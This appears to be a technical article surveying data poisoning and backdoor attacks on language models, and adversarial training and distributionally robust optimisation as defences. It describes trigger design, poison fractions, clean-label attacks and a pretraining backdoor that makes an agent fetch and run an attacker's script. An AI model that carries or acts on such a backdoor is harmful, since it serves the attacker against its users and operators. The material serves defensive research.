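# Adversarial training and distributionally robust optimisation against data poisoning and backdoors in language models

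## Poisoned training data, backdoors and where a defence can act

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. Attackers have many opportunities to poison language models, because developers train them on enormous quantities of text written by strangers, much of it scraped from the public web. The attacker may simply want to make the model worse, or may plant a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger can be a word, a phrase, a writing style or some other pattern.

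Two families of defence train for the worst case. In adversarial training, the defender trains the model on inputs altered, within a limit, to make it fail. In distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), the defender chooses a set of data distributions and trains the model to perform as well as possible on whichever is least favourable. Neither began as a defence against poisoning. Researchers developed adversarial training to counter evasion, in which the attacker alters the inputs to a trained model without interfering with its training. DRO comes from statistics, operations research and control theory.

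### What the attacker is after

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies poisoning by the attacker's aim. An availability attack lowers the model's overall accuracy. In an early attack on spam filters, Nelson and colleagues wrote spam full of words that appear in legitimate mail, and a filter trained on it began to flag legitimate mail as well. Ordinary accuracy tests usually reveal such damage, and the crude method of mislabelling examples can require poisoning a large share of the data. A targeted attack changes the model's answers to one or a few chosen inputs and leaves its other answers unchanged.

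A backdoor ties the bad behaviour to a trigger, which the attacker can then add to almost any input. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) takes the standard example from early work on image classifiers. The model classifies a stop sign correctly unless the sign has a small yellow sticker on it, in which case the model classifies it as a speed limit sign.

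Suppose a company fine-tunes an assistant on 10,000 question-and-answer pairs, and an attacker has inserted 100 of them, or 1 per cent. Each of the 100 is an ordinary customer question with the phrase "marble giraffe" somewhere in it, paired with a flat refusal to help. The phrase does not appear in the other 9,900 pairs.

Training adjusts the model to lower its average loss, which measures how badly it predicts the answers in the data. The clean and poisoned examples hardly conflict, and none contradicts the link between "marble giraffe" and a refusal, so the model can learn that link as well as how to answer customers' questions. After training, it helps a customer who asks how to reset a password but refuses if the same request includes "marble giraffe".

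The attacker could have used the 100 examples for the other aims instead. Wrong answers to 100 random questions would be an availability attack, though probably a weak one with only 1 per cent of the training data poisoned. Repeating the same false date in answer to 100 rewordings of one question about the refund deadline would be a targeted attack.

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. If someone put the trigger phrase into 200 fresh questions and the model refused 180 of them, as the attacker intended, the rate would be 90 per cent. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) pairs this rate with clean performance, which is how well the model does on inputs without the trigger. An attacker wants clean performance to stay unchanged, since a drop would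 arouse suspicion.

Success rates from different experiments are not always comparable. For the main results in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 responses to each triggered prompt and counted a success if any of them contained the attacker's command. They reason that a deployed system encounters a trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. A model that produces the attacker's command in 5 per cent of independent responses would score about 81 per cent by this measure.

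The 100 examples in the toy case are dirty-label poison, which means the answers are wrong for the questions, and a person reading them would notice. In clean-label poisoning, every altered example still has a correct label. The attacker could put "marble giraffe" into 100 requests that the assistant should refuse anyway, such as requests for another customer's address, and supply the proper refusal each time. A reviewer would see nothing wrong except an odd phrase. The attack is likely to be weaker, because the model can learn the refusals from the requests themselves and is less likely to tie them to the phrase. NIST notes that clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples. Goldblum and colleagues describe how attackers have compensated when targeting image classifiers, by distorting the pictures so that their real content is harder to learn and the trigger is the easier cue.

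Triggers need not look odd either. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) lists examples including the meaningless token "cf" at the start of a film review, an innocuous extra sentence, a change of sentence structure, exclamation marks in place of full stops, and an exam question rewritten in mock-Elizabethan English. Hu and colleagues used file paths containing the name of an AI company. Such a path can occur naturally on the victim's machine, so the attacker need not insert anything once the model is in use. A filter that looks for strange strings would miss most of these triggers.

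### How poison gets into a language model

Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge corpus. In instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning, it learns from example requests paired with good answers. Preference training then moves it towards answers that people or other models have judged better. One method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a separate reward model to score answers. Another, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains directly on the comparisons without a reward model. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, point out that pretraining, instruction tuning and RLHF all draw on partly untrusted sources, either the internet or crowdsourced workers.

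Attackers can insert poisoned data in different ways at each stage of training. Publishers of pretraining datasets sometimes distribute a list of web addresses instead of the text, and NIST warns that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. Instruction data may come from a large number of contributors, any of whom could write the 100 examples in the toy case. In preference training, the attacker marks the worse answer as better whenever the trigger appears. According to Anwar and colleagues, Rando and Tramèr found that RLHF was considerably harder to poison than instruction tuning, but that a successful attack achieved more, because the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests of any kind. DPO may be easier to poison. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoored models,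 cites work in which poisoning 0.5 per cent of the DPO data was enough to produce harmful behaviour.

In 2024 Anwar and colleagues could only call pretraining poisoning of language models likely, because almost nobody outside the large laboratories could afford to run the experiment. Researchers have since run it, at least on small models. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, summarised in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describes poisoning 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data, after which three of the four attacks remained measurable through instruction tuning and DPO.

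Hu and colleagues extended this to agents, models that act on a computer. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens (word fragments), with poison making up 0.1 per cent of the corpus. They then turned each model into a command-line agent using only clean data. The attacker wanted the agent to download and run a script from an address the attacker controls. In their most effective design, the poisoned documents were ordinary prose, such as a note on a software change, rather than imitation conversations. They stated that a certain kind of file path calls for the command to download and run the script.

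The attack success rate was low immediately after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the chat format of the test prompts. Clean instruction tuning taught it the format, and the success rate rose. With the file-path trigger, the rate for the 4-billion-parameter model was 92.0 per cent after instruction tuning, 91.3 per cent after DPO and 92.7 per cent after a final round of reinforcement learning, all on the 32-sample count. With a rare string of Unicode characters as the trigger, the final rate was only 10.5 per cent, so the backdoor's survival depends heavily on the trigger the attacker chooses.

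Tests on clean inputs did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned models of that size averaged 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3 per cent for an unpoisoned one. On a standard set of ordinary shell tasks, the poisoned agents never issued the command.

### Preventing a backdoor and repairing a model

Goldblum and colleagues distinguish defences that stop poison from taking effect during training from defences that repair a model afterwards. They treat the detection of bad data or bad models as a separate category. The defender has different resources to work with when preventing poisoning than when repairing a model.

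Suppose the company in the toy case does its own fine-tuning. It has all 10,000 examples, including the 100 bad ones, and it controls the training procedure. It does not know which examples are bad or what the phrase is, and it may have no reason to suspect an attack. A preventive defence has to produce a clean model from this data, and it must not do much harm when the data contains no bad examples.

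Now suppose the company downloads the assistant after someone else has tuned it. The company has no access to the poisoned examples, but it can read and change the model's parameters and may also have a small set of examples it trusts. These are the usual assumptions for repair methods in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks and safeguards. The company again doesn't know the trigger, and it has to remove a behaviour it has never seen.

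One defence is to search for the trigger. For image classifiers, Neural Cleanse computes the smallest change that would push images into each possible label, and treats an unusually small one as the likely trigger. Anwar and colleagues doubt that this kind of search carries over easily to language models, because their space of inputs is so large. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^25 five-token sequences, and an assistant has no short list of labels to check them against.

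Further training on clean data is the other obvious repair, but here too the results from image networks do not carry over well to language models. In 2020 Goldblum and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a whole image network on clean data virtually eliminated backdoors planted in pretraining. In language models, Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that standard safety fine-tuning mostly left a planted backdoor in place (cited by Anwar and colleagues), and the backdoors in the poisoned agents above survived three rounds of clean training. The toy case suggests a reason. Clean examples do not contain "marble giraffe", so training on them has little direct effect on how the model responds to the phrase.

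NIST cites a result by Khaddaj and colleagues that, without assumptions about the attack, backdoors are indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the data. If "marble giraffe" were the name of a product in a lawsuit, for example, the company's own lawyers might have written the same 100 refusals, and the training set would be identical. A defence therefore has to make an assumption about the attack, such as that poisoned examples are few or that the trigger is the strongest signal in the data.

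Attackers can read about those assumptions and design adaptive attacks, which are attacks made with knowledge of the defence. A good score against attacks that predate a defence is therefore weak evidence that it works. For example, if the defender discards examples that sit far from all the others, the attacker can place the poisoned examples close together so that they are not isolated, as Koh and colleagues did in work that Goldblum and colleagues describe. Tramèr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to get past 13 published defences against evasion, which is why NIST gives weight to such tests.

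### Training for the worst case

Ordinary training picks the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss ℓ over the n examples in the data, where x is an input and y its answer:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

Worst-case training first fixes a set S of conditions the model might face, then picks the parameters whose highest loss over the set is lowest:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{s\in S}\ L(\theta,s)$$

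Suppose the company is choosing between two finished models. Model A has a loss of 0.20 on customers' questions as written and 3.00 on the same questions with "marble giraffe" added, the right answer being the helpful one in both cases. Model B has losses of 0.25 and 0.30. Model B's loss is 0.05 higher on ordinary questions, but its worst-case loss is far lower. The worst-case loss reached by the minimisation is an upper bound on the loss for every member of S. The bound does not cover conditions outside S, and the company cannot directly add the phrase to S because it does not know what the phrase is.

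Adversarial training fills the set with altered inputs. Each input may change by some δ, up to a limit ε called the perturbation budget, and keeps its correct answer:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(\theta;x_i+\delta_i,y_i)$$

DRO fills the set with data distributions, that is, with different accounts of which examples occur and how often. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, write it in this form, up to notation:

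$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\left[\ell(\theta;x,y)\right]$$

Here 𝒫 is the ambiguity set, the collection of distributions Q that the defender is prepared to face, and 𝔼 is the average loss under one of them. Kuhn and colleagues trace the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a seller should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. A common modern choice for 𝒫 is the set of all distributions within a fixed radius of the observed data. A radius of zero gives ordinary training. A larger radius covers more attacks but also means training the model for more situations that will never arise.

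Defining a radius requires a measure of distance between distributions, and much of the work on DRO uses the Wasserstein distance. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (2017) defines this as the smallest total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, where each share of the data that moves contributes its size times the distance it travels. If the smallest total movement that turns a clean data set into a poisoned one leaves 9,900 of 10,000 examples in place and moves the other 100 by 2 units each, the Wasserstein distance is 0.01 × 2 = 0.02.

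Shifting all 10,000 examples by 0.02 units each can use no more of the radius than heavily rewriting a few of them, so the same radius covers both kinds of attack. With text, the defender also has to choose how to measure the distance between two examples, and that choice affects which attacks fall inside the radius.

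## Adversarial training on perturbed inputs and its guarantee

Adversarial training began as a defence against evasion, but a short proof shows that it also helps against one kind of data poisoning, the clean-label availability attack. In this attack, the attacker may change every training input a little, must leave every label correct, and wants the model to do badly on ordinary inputs.

*A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes data owners who poison their own pictures by perturbing them before publication, so that anyone who trains on scraped copies ends up with a poor model. Such an owner controls the whole data set, so most of the experiments below poison every training image.

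### The standard algorithm

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) sets out the version of adversarial training that most later work uses. It alternates between an inner search for perturbations that maximise the loss and an outer step that updates the parameters. For images whose colour values run from 0 to 255, a common perturbation budget is a change of up to 8 in each value, written 8/255.

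Training on one batch of examples goes like this:

1. Start each input at a random point within ε of the original.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows for each pixel value whether raising it would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a value has gone more than ε from the original, put it back at the edge of the allowed range.
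5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times.
6. Update the parameters to lower the loss on the resulting inputs, paired with their original labels.

Steps 2 to 4 are projected gradient ascent, usually abbreviated PGD because it is gradient descent on the negative of the loss. In symbols, with Π standing for step 4:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_{x}\,\ell(\theta;x^{t},y)\right)$$

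After K repetitions, the outer step updates the parameters over a batch of m examples with learning rate γ:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\gamma\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla_{\theta}\,\ell(\theta;x_i^{K},y_i)$$

If a pixel has a value of 100 and the budget is 8, the allowed range is 92 to 108. The search might start at 105 and move in steps of 1.6. If raising the value raises the loss, the search moves to 106.6 and then to 108.2, which the projection cuts to 108. Each step needs its own pass through the network, so adversarial training takes a lot of compute.

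The inner search may miss the worst change, because the loss can have many separate peaks within the budget. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points for each of a few images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They concluded that other gradient-based attacks would probably not do much better, though they could not rule out isolated higher peaks. Their best networks kept more than 89 per cent accuracy on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 46 per cent on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) against the strongest attacks they tried.

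### Why adversarial training bounds the error on clean data

Those figures concern altered test inputs. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) links adversarial training to poisoning. Let D be the clean data distribution, which the defender never sees, and D̂ the poisoned one. The ordinary risk R_nat(f, D) is the average loss of a model f on D. The adversarial risk R_adv(f, D̂) is the average, over D̂, of the highest loss within ε of each input.

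The theorem uses the ∞-Wasserstein distance between D and D̂. This is the length of the longest single move when one distribution is moved onto the other in the way that keeps that longest move as short as possible. Moving 100 of 10,000 examples by 2 units each, which gave an ordinary Wasserstein distance of 0.02, gives an ∞-Wasserstein distance of 2. Tao and colleagues also treat examples with different labels as infinitely far apart. The ball of radius ε around D therefore contains the distributions that an attacker can reach by moving each input at most ε without changing its label.

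The theorem is that if D̂ lies within ε of D, then for every model f

$$R_{\text{nat}}(f,D)\ \le\ \max_{D'\in B_{\infty}(\hat D,\varepsilon)}R_{\text{nat}}(f,D')\ =\ R_{\text{adv}}(f,\hat D)$$

The inequality holds because the attack can be reversed. If the attacker moved each clean input by at most ε, then each poisoned input can be moved back by at most ε, so D is in the ball around D̂. The highest risk in the ball is therefore at least the risk on D.

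The equality takes two steps to prove. Every distribution in the ball can be produced by moving each input by at most ε, so the loss at the new position is no higher than the highest loss within ε of the old one. Averaging over all the inputs shows that no distribution in the ball has a risk above R_adv(f, D̂). Conversely, moving each input to the position within ε where its loss is highest produces a distribution in the ball whose risk is exactly R_adv(f, D̂).

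Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, had already proved the equality for classification error. It means that adversarial training is DRO with an ∞-Wasserstein ball as its ambiguity set. This depends on the limit applying to each input separately. Kuhn and colleagues show that, with the ordinary Wasserstein distance, the worst case can move a smaller and smaller share of the data farther and farther, which a per-input limit would forbid. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, caution that published definitions of adversarial risk differ subtly and that some are not mathematically rigorous.

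The theorem is useful because the defender can minimise R_adv(f, D̂) using only the poisoned data. The guarantee is weaker in practice because PGD may miss the worst perturbation, which makes the measured adversarial loss lower than the true bound. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the result also has to generalise, since the defender has only a finite sample from D̂.

### A worked example with many weak features

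Tao and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a classification problem simple enough to solve by hand. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature has mean y, and d weak features each have mean ηy, with η = 0.01. Every feature has independent noise with standard deviation σ = 1. A single weak feature is almost useless, but 10,000 of them together are as informative as the strong one.

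The best classifier for clean data gives the strong feature a weight of 1 and each weak feature a weight of η, adds up the weighted features and answers with the sign of the total. It is right whenever y times the total is positive. That quantity has mean 1 + dη² and standard deviation √(1 + dη²). Writing Φ(z) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, the accuracy is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{1+d\eta^2}{\sqrt{1+d\eta^2}}\right)=\Phi\left(\sqrt{1+d\eta^2}\right)$$

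With 10,000 weak features dη² is 1, and the accuracy is Φ(1.41), or about 92 per cent.

Now the attacker moves each weak feature by ε = 2η = 0.02 against the label, so that its mean goes from 0.01y to −0.01y. The move is a fiftieth of the noise in that feature. The best classifier for the poisoned data gives every weak feature a weight of −η, and its accuracy on clean data is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{1-d\eta^2}{\sqrt{1+d\eta^2}}\right)$$

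With 10,000 weak features, this is Φ(0), or 50 per cent, which is no better than chance. The same classifier scores 92 per cent on fresh poisoned data, so a defender who tests it on held-out training data will see nothing wrong.

Adversarial training with a budget of 0.02 avoids this. A negative weight on a weak feature fits the poisoned data, but the simulated attacker can move the feature's mean from −0.01y to +0.01y, where a negative weight does harm. A positive weight already does so on the poisoned data without any perturbation. The best weight is therefore zero, so the model uses only the strong feature and its accuracy is Φ(1), or 84 per cent, however many weak features there are.

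| Weak features | dη² | Ordinary training, clean data | Ordinary training, poisoned data | Adversarial training, poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | Φ(1.41) = 92% | Φ(0) = 50% | Φ(1) = 84% |
| 30,000 | 3 | Φ(2) = 98% | Φ(−1) = 16% | Φ(1) = 84% |

The bound is tight here. For the adversarially trained classifier, the simulated attacker can only cut the strong feature's mean from 1 to 0.98, which gives an adversarial error of 16.4 per cent on the poisoned data. The true error on clean data is 15.9 per cent. However, adversarial training loses some accuracy because the weak features were useful before the attack. With 30,000 of them, its accuracy is 14 points below what clean data would have allowed.

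### Results on CIFAR-10

Tao and colleagues tested six attacks on CIFAR-10, each of which changes every training image by at most 8/255 and keeps its label. Feng and colleagues devised one, which trains a separate network to generate the perturbations. The other five are quicker. Two perturb each image individually, one so that an ordinary model mistakes it for a particular wrong class and the other so that the model recognises the right class more easily. Two more do the same with a single perturbation shared by all the images in a class, and the last adds one random pattern per class. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on clean test images, from a single run of each experiment.

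| Poison in the training set | Ordinary training | Training with random noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.62% | 94.26% | 85.18% |
| Feng and colleagues' generated perturbations | 15.76% | 17.10% | 82.84% |
| Towards a wrong class, per image | 15.70% | 17.32% | 84.18% |
| Towards the right class, per image | 61.35% | 63.36% | 86.74% |
| Towards a wrong class, shared | 9.40% | 10.52% | 86.37% |
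| Towards the right class, shared | 13.58% | 14.37% | 83.18% |
| Random pattern per class | 10.12% | 27.56% | 84.57% |

The random patterns took about six seconds to generate, compared with five days for Feng and colleagues' method, and they reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to roughly the 10 per cent that guessing would score. The network learned to recognise the patterns and largely ignored the pictures. Adversarial training brought accuracy back to between 82 and 87 per cent in every case. Training with random noise of the same size did little, so the recovery comes from searching for harmful perturbations. A defender whose data was clean would still lose more than nine percentage points of accuracy by using adversarial training.

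Tao and colleagues also varied the defender's budget in a test that measured perturbations by Euclidean distance. The best budget was about 0.1 against the random patterns and between 0.25 and 0.4 against the four other quick attacks. The theorem's condition is therefore sufficient for protection but not always necessary.

### When the premises fail

If the attacker can change labels, the ∞-Wasserstein distance is infinite and the theorem gives no bound. It therefore does not cover the dirty-label version of the "marble giraffe" attack. Adversarial training may even entrench a wrong label. Ordinary training on a dog labelled "cat" teaches the model that this one picture is a cat, whereas adversarial training teaches it the same about every picture within the perturbation budget around it.

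The assumption that changes are small must hold for every example. A single completely rewritten or new example can put the poisoned data outside the ball, even if the attacker changes nothing else. An attacker who adds 100 examples to a data set of 10,000 has not perturbed any existing example, and the new ones need not lie near any clean example.

The defender also chooses which perturbations count as small, and this choice can greatly affect the result. Tao and colleagues show this with a data set, built by Shah and colleagues, that stacks a handwritten digit on top of a photograph. Both indicate the class, but ordinary networks learn only the digit. When the digits were randomised, a ResNet-50 scored 48.9 per cent on this two-class task. Adversarial training that let every pixel change by up to 0.3 (on a scale from 0 to 1) raised the score to only 49.2 per cent. Adversarial training that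 let the digit half change completely and the photograph half not at all raised it to 88.6 per cent. That defence required knowing where the misleading cue was, which a defender facing an unknown trigger does not.

The remaining premise is that the defender's perturbation budget is at least as large as the attacker's, but an attacker can use a larger one. Wang, Wang and Wang (2021), in *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise*, poisoned CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 32/255 and tested networks adversarially trained at 8/255. They generated the perturbations with a model that was itself adversarially trained, because adversarial training ignores the brittle patterns that ordinary models rely on. They also pushed every image in a class towards the same wrong class, which taught the network to treat the features of one class as signs of another. Choosing the wrong class at random had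 little effect.

Accuracy fell from 85.14 to 56.52 per cent on clean images and from 51.71 to 0.57 per cent on adversarially altered ones. The networks still scored above 90 per cent under attack on the poisoned training images, so the training figures would have reassured the defender.

### Attacks that stay within the budget

An attacker can also stay within the budget and target a property that the theorem does not cover. In *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) targeted the model's resistance to altered test inputs, which adversarial training is meant to provide. They perturbed each training image to make its correct class easier to recognise. With both budgets at 8/255, a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images rose from 82.17 to 88.07 per cent, while its accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack fell from 50.63 to 37.61 per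 cent.

The Gaussian example shows why. This time the attacker moves every feature by 0.02 towards the label, which raises a weak feature's mean from 0.01y to 0.03y. The simulated attacker in training moves it back by 0.02, to its clean value of 0.01y. Adversarial training therefore produces the same classifier as ordinary training on clean data, which uses the weak features. With 30,000 weak features, this classifier is right 98 per cent of the time on clean inputs but at most 16 per cent of the time when someone moves each feature by 0.02 at test time. A classifier that used only the strong feature would still be right 84 per cent of the time.

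A larger defence budget solves the problem. In the Gaussian example, ε + η, or 0.03, is enough. A budget of 2ε is enough for any data, because an altered test input lies within ε of a clean input, which lies within ε of its poisoned version. On CIFAR-10, raising the defender's budget to 14/255 restored accuracy under the PGD attack to 52.92 per cent, with clean accuracy at 80.00 per cent. But finding the right budget takes repeated training runs.

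This attack also needs control of much of the data. When Tao and colleagues poisoned only a fifth of the images, training on the full set gave 50.56 per cent accuracy under the PGD attack, compared with 49.78 per cent for training on the clean four-fifths alone. Someone who controls 0.1 per cent of a pretraining corpus has far less control than the attack needs.

In *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tried to reduce clean accuracy with perturbations that stayed within the defender's budget. Their attack, EntF, is named after the "entangled features" it induces, which make the poisoned data less useful whether or not the defender uses adversarial training. Their released code trains a reference model, computes a centre for each class, and then generates the perturbations by one of two methods, "push" or "pull".

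When the attacker and defender both had a perturbation budget of 8/255, EntF cut the clean accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model by 13.31 points. Wen and colleagues say this is seven times the effect of earlier attacks and equivalent to discarding 83 per cent of the training data. They report that the attack also works when only part of the data is poisoned and when the defender uses a larger budget.

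EntF does not contradict the theorem, because the bound is well above the ordinary error on real images. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a network adversarially trained on clean CIFAR-10 data misclassified about 15 per cent of ordinary test images and 48 per cent of adversarially altered ones. If the adversarial error on the poisoned data is similar, the ordinary error could rise by more than 30 percentage points before reaching the bound. The theorem guarantees a low risk on clean data only when the adversarial risk on the poisoned data is low, and it does not guarantee that training can achieve this.

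### Why the bound does not cover triggers

The theorem bounds only clean performance, which a backdoor does not change. The attacker cares about the loss on T(x), the input x with the trigger added, and the inequality does not include this loss. A backdoored model could answer every clean question correctly and fail on every triggered one. Its ordinary risk would then be zero, which is consistent with any bound on that risk.

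The random-pattern attack on CIFAR-10 is closely related to a backdoor. If an attacker puts the patterns on every training image, the network never learns to recognise the pictures and does badly on any test with clean images. When only a small share of the images have a pattern, the network has to learn the pictures as well, so it can score well on clean images and still respond to the pattern.

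The 2ε argument extends the guarantee to very small triggers. If the labels are correct and neither the poisoning nor the trigger moves any input by more than ε, every triggered input lies within 2ε of a poisoned training input. The adversarial risk at a budget of 2ε then bounds the triggered loss from above. Most triggers are larger than this. A yellow sticker on a stop sign affects few pixels but changes them by far more than 8/255. Some experiments have found that adversarial training at ordinary budgets makes backdoors more effective.

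### What a small change to text could be

The experiments described so far all used images. The proof also works for text because it holds for any distance that is the same in both directions, but the defender has to choose that distance. Pixel values can change by small amounts, whereas a gradient step away from the word "refund" does not usually lead to another word.

One option is to measure a perturbation by the number of words replaced. If a request has ten words, each with five acceptable synonyms, there are 50 ways to replace one word and 1,125 ways to replace two, and a computer can search all 1,175. This set contains no insertions, though, so the training never includes a question with "marble giraffe" added.

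If insertions and deletions also count, "marble giraffe" is a change of two words, and the token "cf" in front of a film review is a change of one. Another trigger listed by Zhou and colleagues, the sentence "I watched this 3D movie last weekend", is a change of seven, and their mock-Elizabethan exam question changes nearly every word while keeping the meaning. Allowing insertions also makes the inner search far harder because the vocabulary is so large, which is the same reason an unknown trigger is hard to find.

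Perturbing a request may also change its correct answer. Two insertions turn "Please cancel my order" into "Please do not cancel my order". A budget large enough to cover the trigger phrase therefore also allows edits that produce requests needing a different answer, and training on those requests with the original answer would teach the model to ignore the word "not".

The defender can avoid the search over words by perturbing embeddings, the vectors into which a language model converts its tokens. Gradient ascent works on these much as it does on pixels. However, a small ball around the embedding of "refund" may contain no other word's embedding, in which case the training covers no change that an attacker could type. A larger ball may include words with quite different meanings. Insertions also remain a problem if the distance compares embeddings position by position. Adding "marble giraffe"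 at the start of a question shifts every later word, so it counts as a change to the whole question.

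## Training against simulated poisons

A defender can simulate the poisoning itself rather than changes to a finished model's inputs. To do this, the defender alters some training examples so that learning from them would make the model fail on others. The model then trains on both groups with their original labels. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues developed this approach for image classifiers in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021), and later methods apply related ideas to text.

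### Targeted poisoning as a two-level problem

Suppose the aim of a targeted attack is to have one photograph of a bird, x_t, classified under the wrong label y_a, "dog". The attacker cannot alter the photograph or the model, only a set P of training examples, whose labels stay correct. If C is the rest of the training data, the attacker's problem is

$$\min_{P}\ \ell(\theta(P);x_t,y_a)\quad\text{where}\quad\theta(P)=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{(x,y)\in C\cup P}\ell(\theta;x,y)$$

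The problem has two levels because the attacker's loss depends on parameters that the victim's training produces. Finding the exact effect of one change to P would take a complete training run, so practical attacks approximate that effect. An attacker targeting a finished model needs only a single gradient computation to work out how to change an input.

One approximation is gradient matching. The attacker works out how the parameters would move if x_t were in the training data with the label y_a. The attacker then alters the poisons until training on them, with their correct labels, moves the parameters in the same direction. The measure of agreement is the cosine similarity between the two gradients:

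$$\frac{\langle g_t,g_P\rangle}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_P\|}\qquad g_t=\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta;x_t,y_a),\quad g_P=\sum_{(x,y)\in P}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta;x,y)$$

Suppose a model has two parameters, and training on the mislabelled photograph would move them by (0.3, −0.4). An unaltered picture of a dog moves them by (0.8, 0.6), which gives a similarity of 0. If the attacker can alter the dog picture so that it moves them by (0.6, −0.8), the similarity is 1. Training on the correctly labelled dog then moves the parameters in the same direction as training on a bird labelled "dog".

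The defender wants the loss on y_a to stay high even against the attacker's best poisons. Geiping and colleagues point out that the attacker and the defender both change the training inputs, so any algorithm for crafting poisons can also be used in a defence. The defender does not know the real target but can draw substitute targets from the training data.

### Crafting poisons in every batch

The defence repeats these steps throughout training:

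1. Draw a batch of training images.
2. Assign each image to a poison group with probability s, and otherwise to a target group. With a batch of 128 and s = 0.75, this gives about 96 poisons and 32 targets.
3. Choose a wrong label for the targets. For gradient matching, this is the most common label in the poison group.
4. Alter the poison group, within the perturbation budget, so that training on it would push the model towards the wrong label for the targets.
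5. Put the two groups back together with their original labels, and update the model.

An attacker might run about 250 optimisation steps on the poisons, whereas the defender runs five per batch. But the defender can use the current model, while a real attacker has to use a substitute and hope that the victim's model behaves similarly.

Geiping and colleagues tested the defence with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, usually over 20 trials, each with a new target or trigger and a newly trained model. For gradient matching, the attacker could alter 1 per cent of the training images, changing each pixel value by up to 16/255. The table also includes MetaPoison, which crafts poisons by simulating several training steps ahead, and two feature-collision attacks, Poison Frogs and Bullseye Polytope, which alter poisons so that their internal features in the network resemble the target's. The hidden-trigger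 attack makes the poisons' features resemble those of images with a trigger patch, so the patch never appears in the training data.

| Attack | Part of the network trained on poisoned data | Success, no defence | Success, defender simulates the same attack | Success, defender simulates gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | All, from scratch | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| MetaPoison | All, from scratch | 69.5% | 10% | 10% |
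| Bullseye Polytope | All, from a pretrained model | 80% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Last layer | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Poison Frogs | Last layer | 100% | 15% | 0% |
| Hidden trigger | Last layer | 55.6% | 24.8% | 3.3% |

No successful attacks in 20 trials is strong evidence of improvement, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent. The MetaPoison figures are weaker evidence because they come from ready-made poisons for only ten targets, all birds that the attacker wanted classified as dogs. In the gradient-matching experiment, the defence reduced accuracy on clean images from 92.0 to 88.3 per cent and made training take much longer.

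Where possible, the attacks were adaptive. The attacker trained a model with the same defence and settings, then crafted the poisons on that model. Geiping and colleagues also tried running the defence inside the poison-crafting procedure, but this weakened the attack.

Plots of the network's internal features suggest why the defence works. In an undefended network, feature-collision poisons gather around the target and draw it into their own class. A defended network instead assigns the poisons near the target to the target's true class, despite their training labels. It treats them as noisy examples of that class, so the target is still classified correctly.

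The method needs no trusted clean data, but the defender must guess the type and maximum size of the perturbation and choose s. When only the last layer was retrained, the Bullseye Polytope attack succeeded in 90 per cent of trials with s = 0.25, 70 per cent with s = 0.5 and 10 per cent with s = 0.75. Ordinary adversarial training at 8/255 cut the success rate to 5 per cent in the same test, but its clean accuracy was only 77.8 per cent, compared with 88.6 per cent for training against simulated poisons. Two filters that remove suspicious examples did better than either method, stopping every attack while keeping clean accuracy above 91 per cent, though they had an advantage in this test because the poisons formed a conspicuous cluster.

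### From one trigger to another

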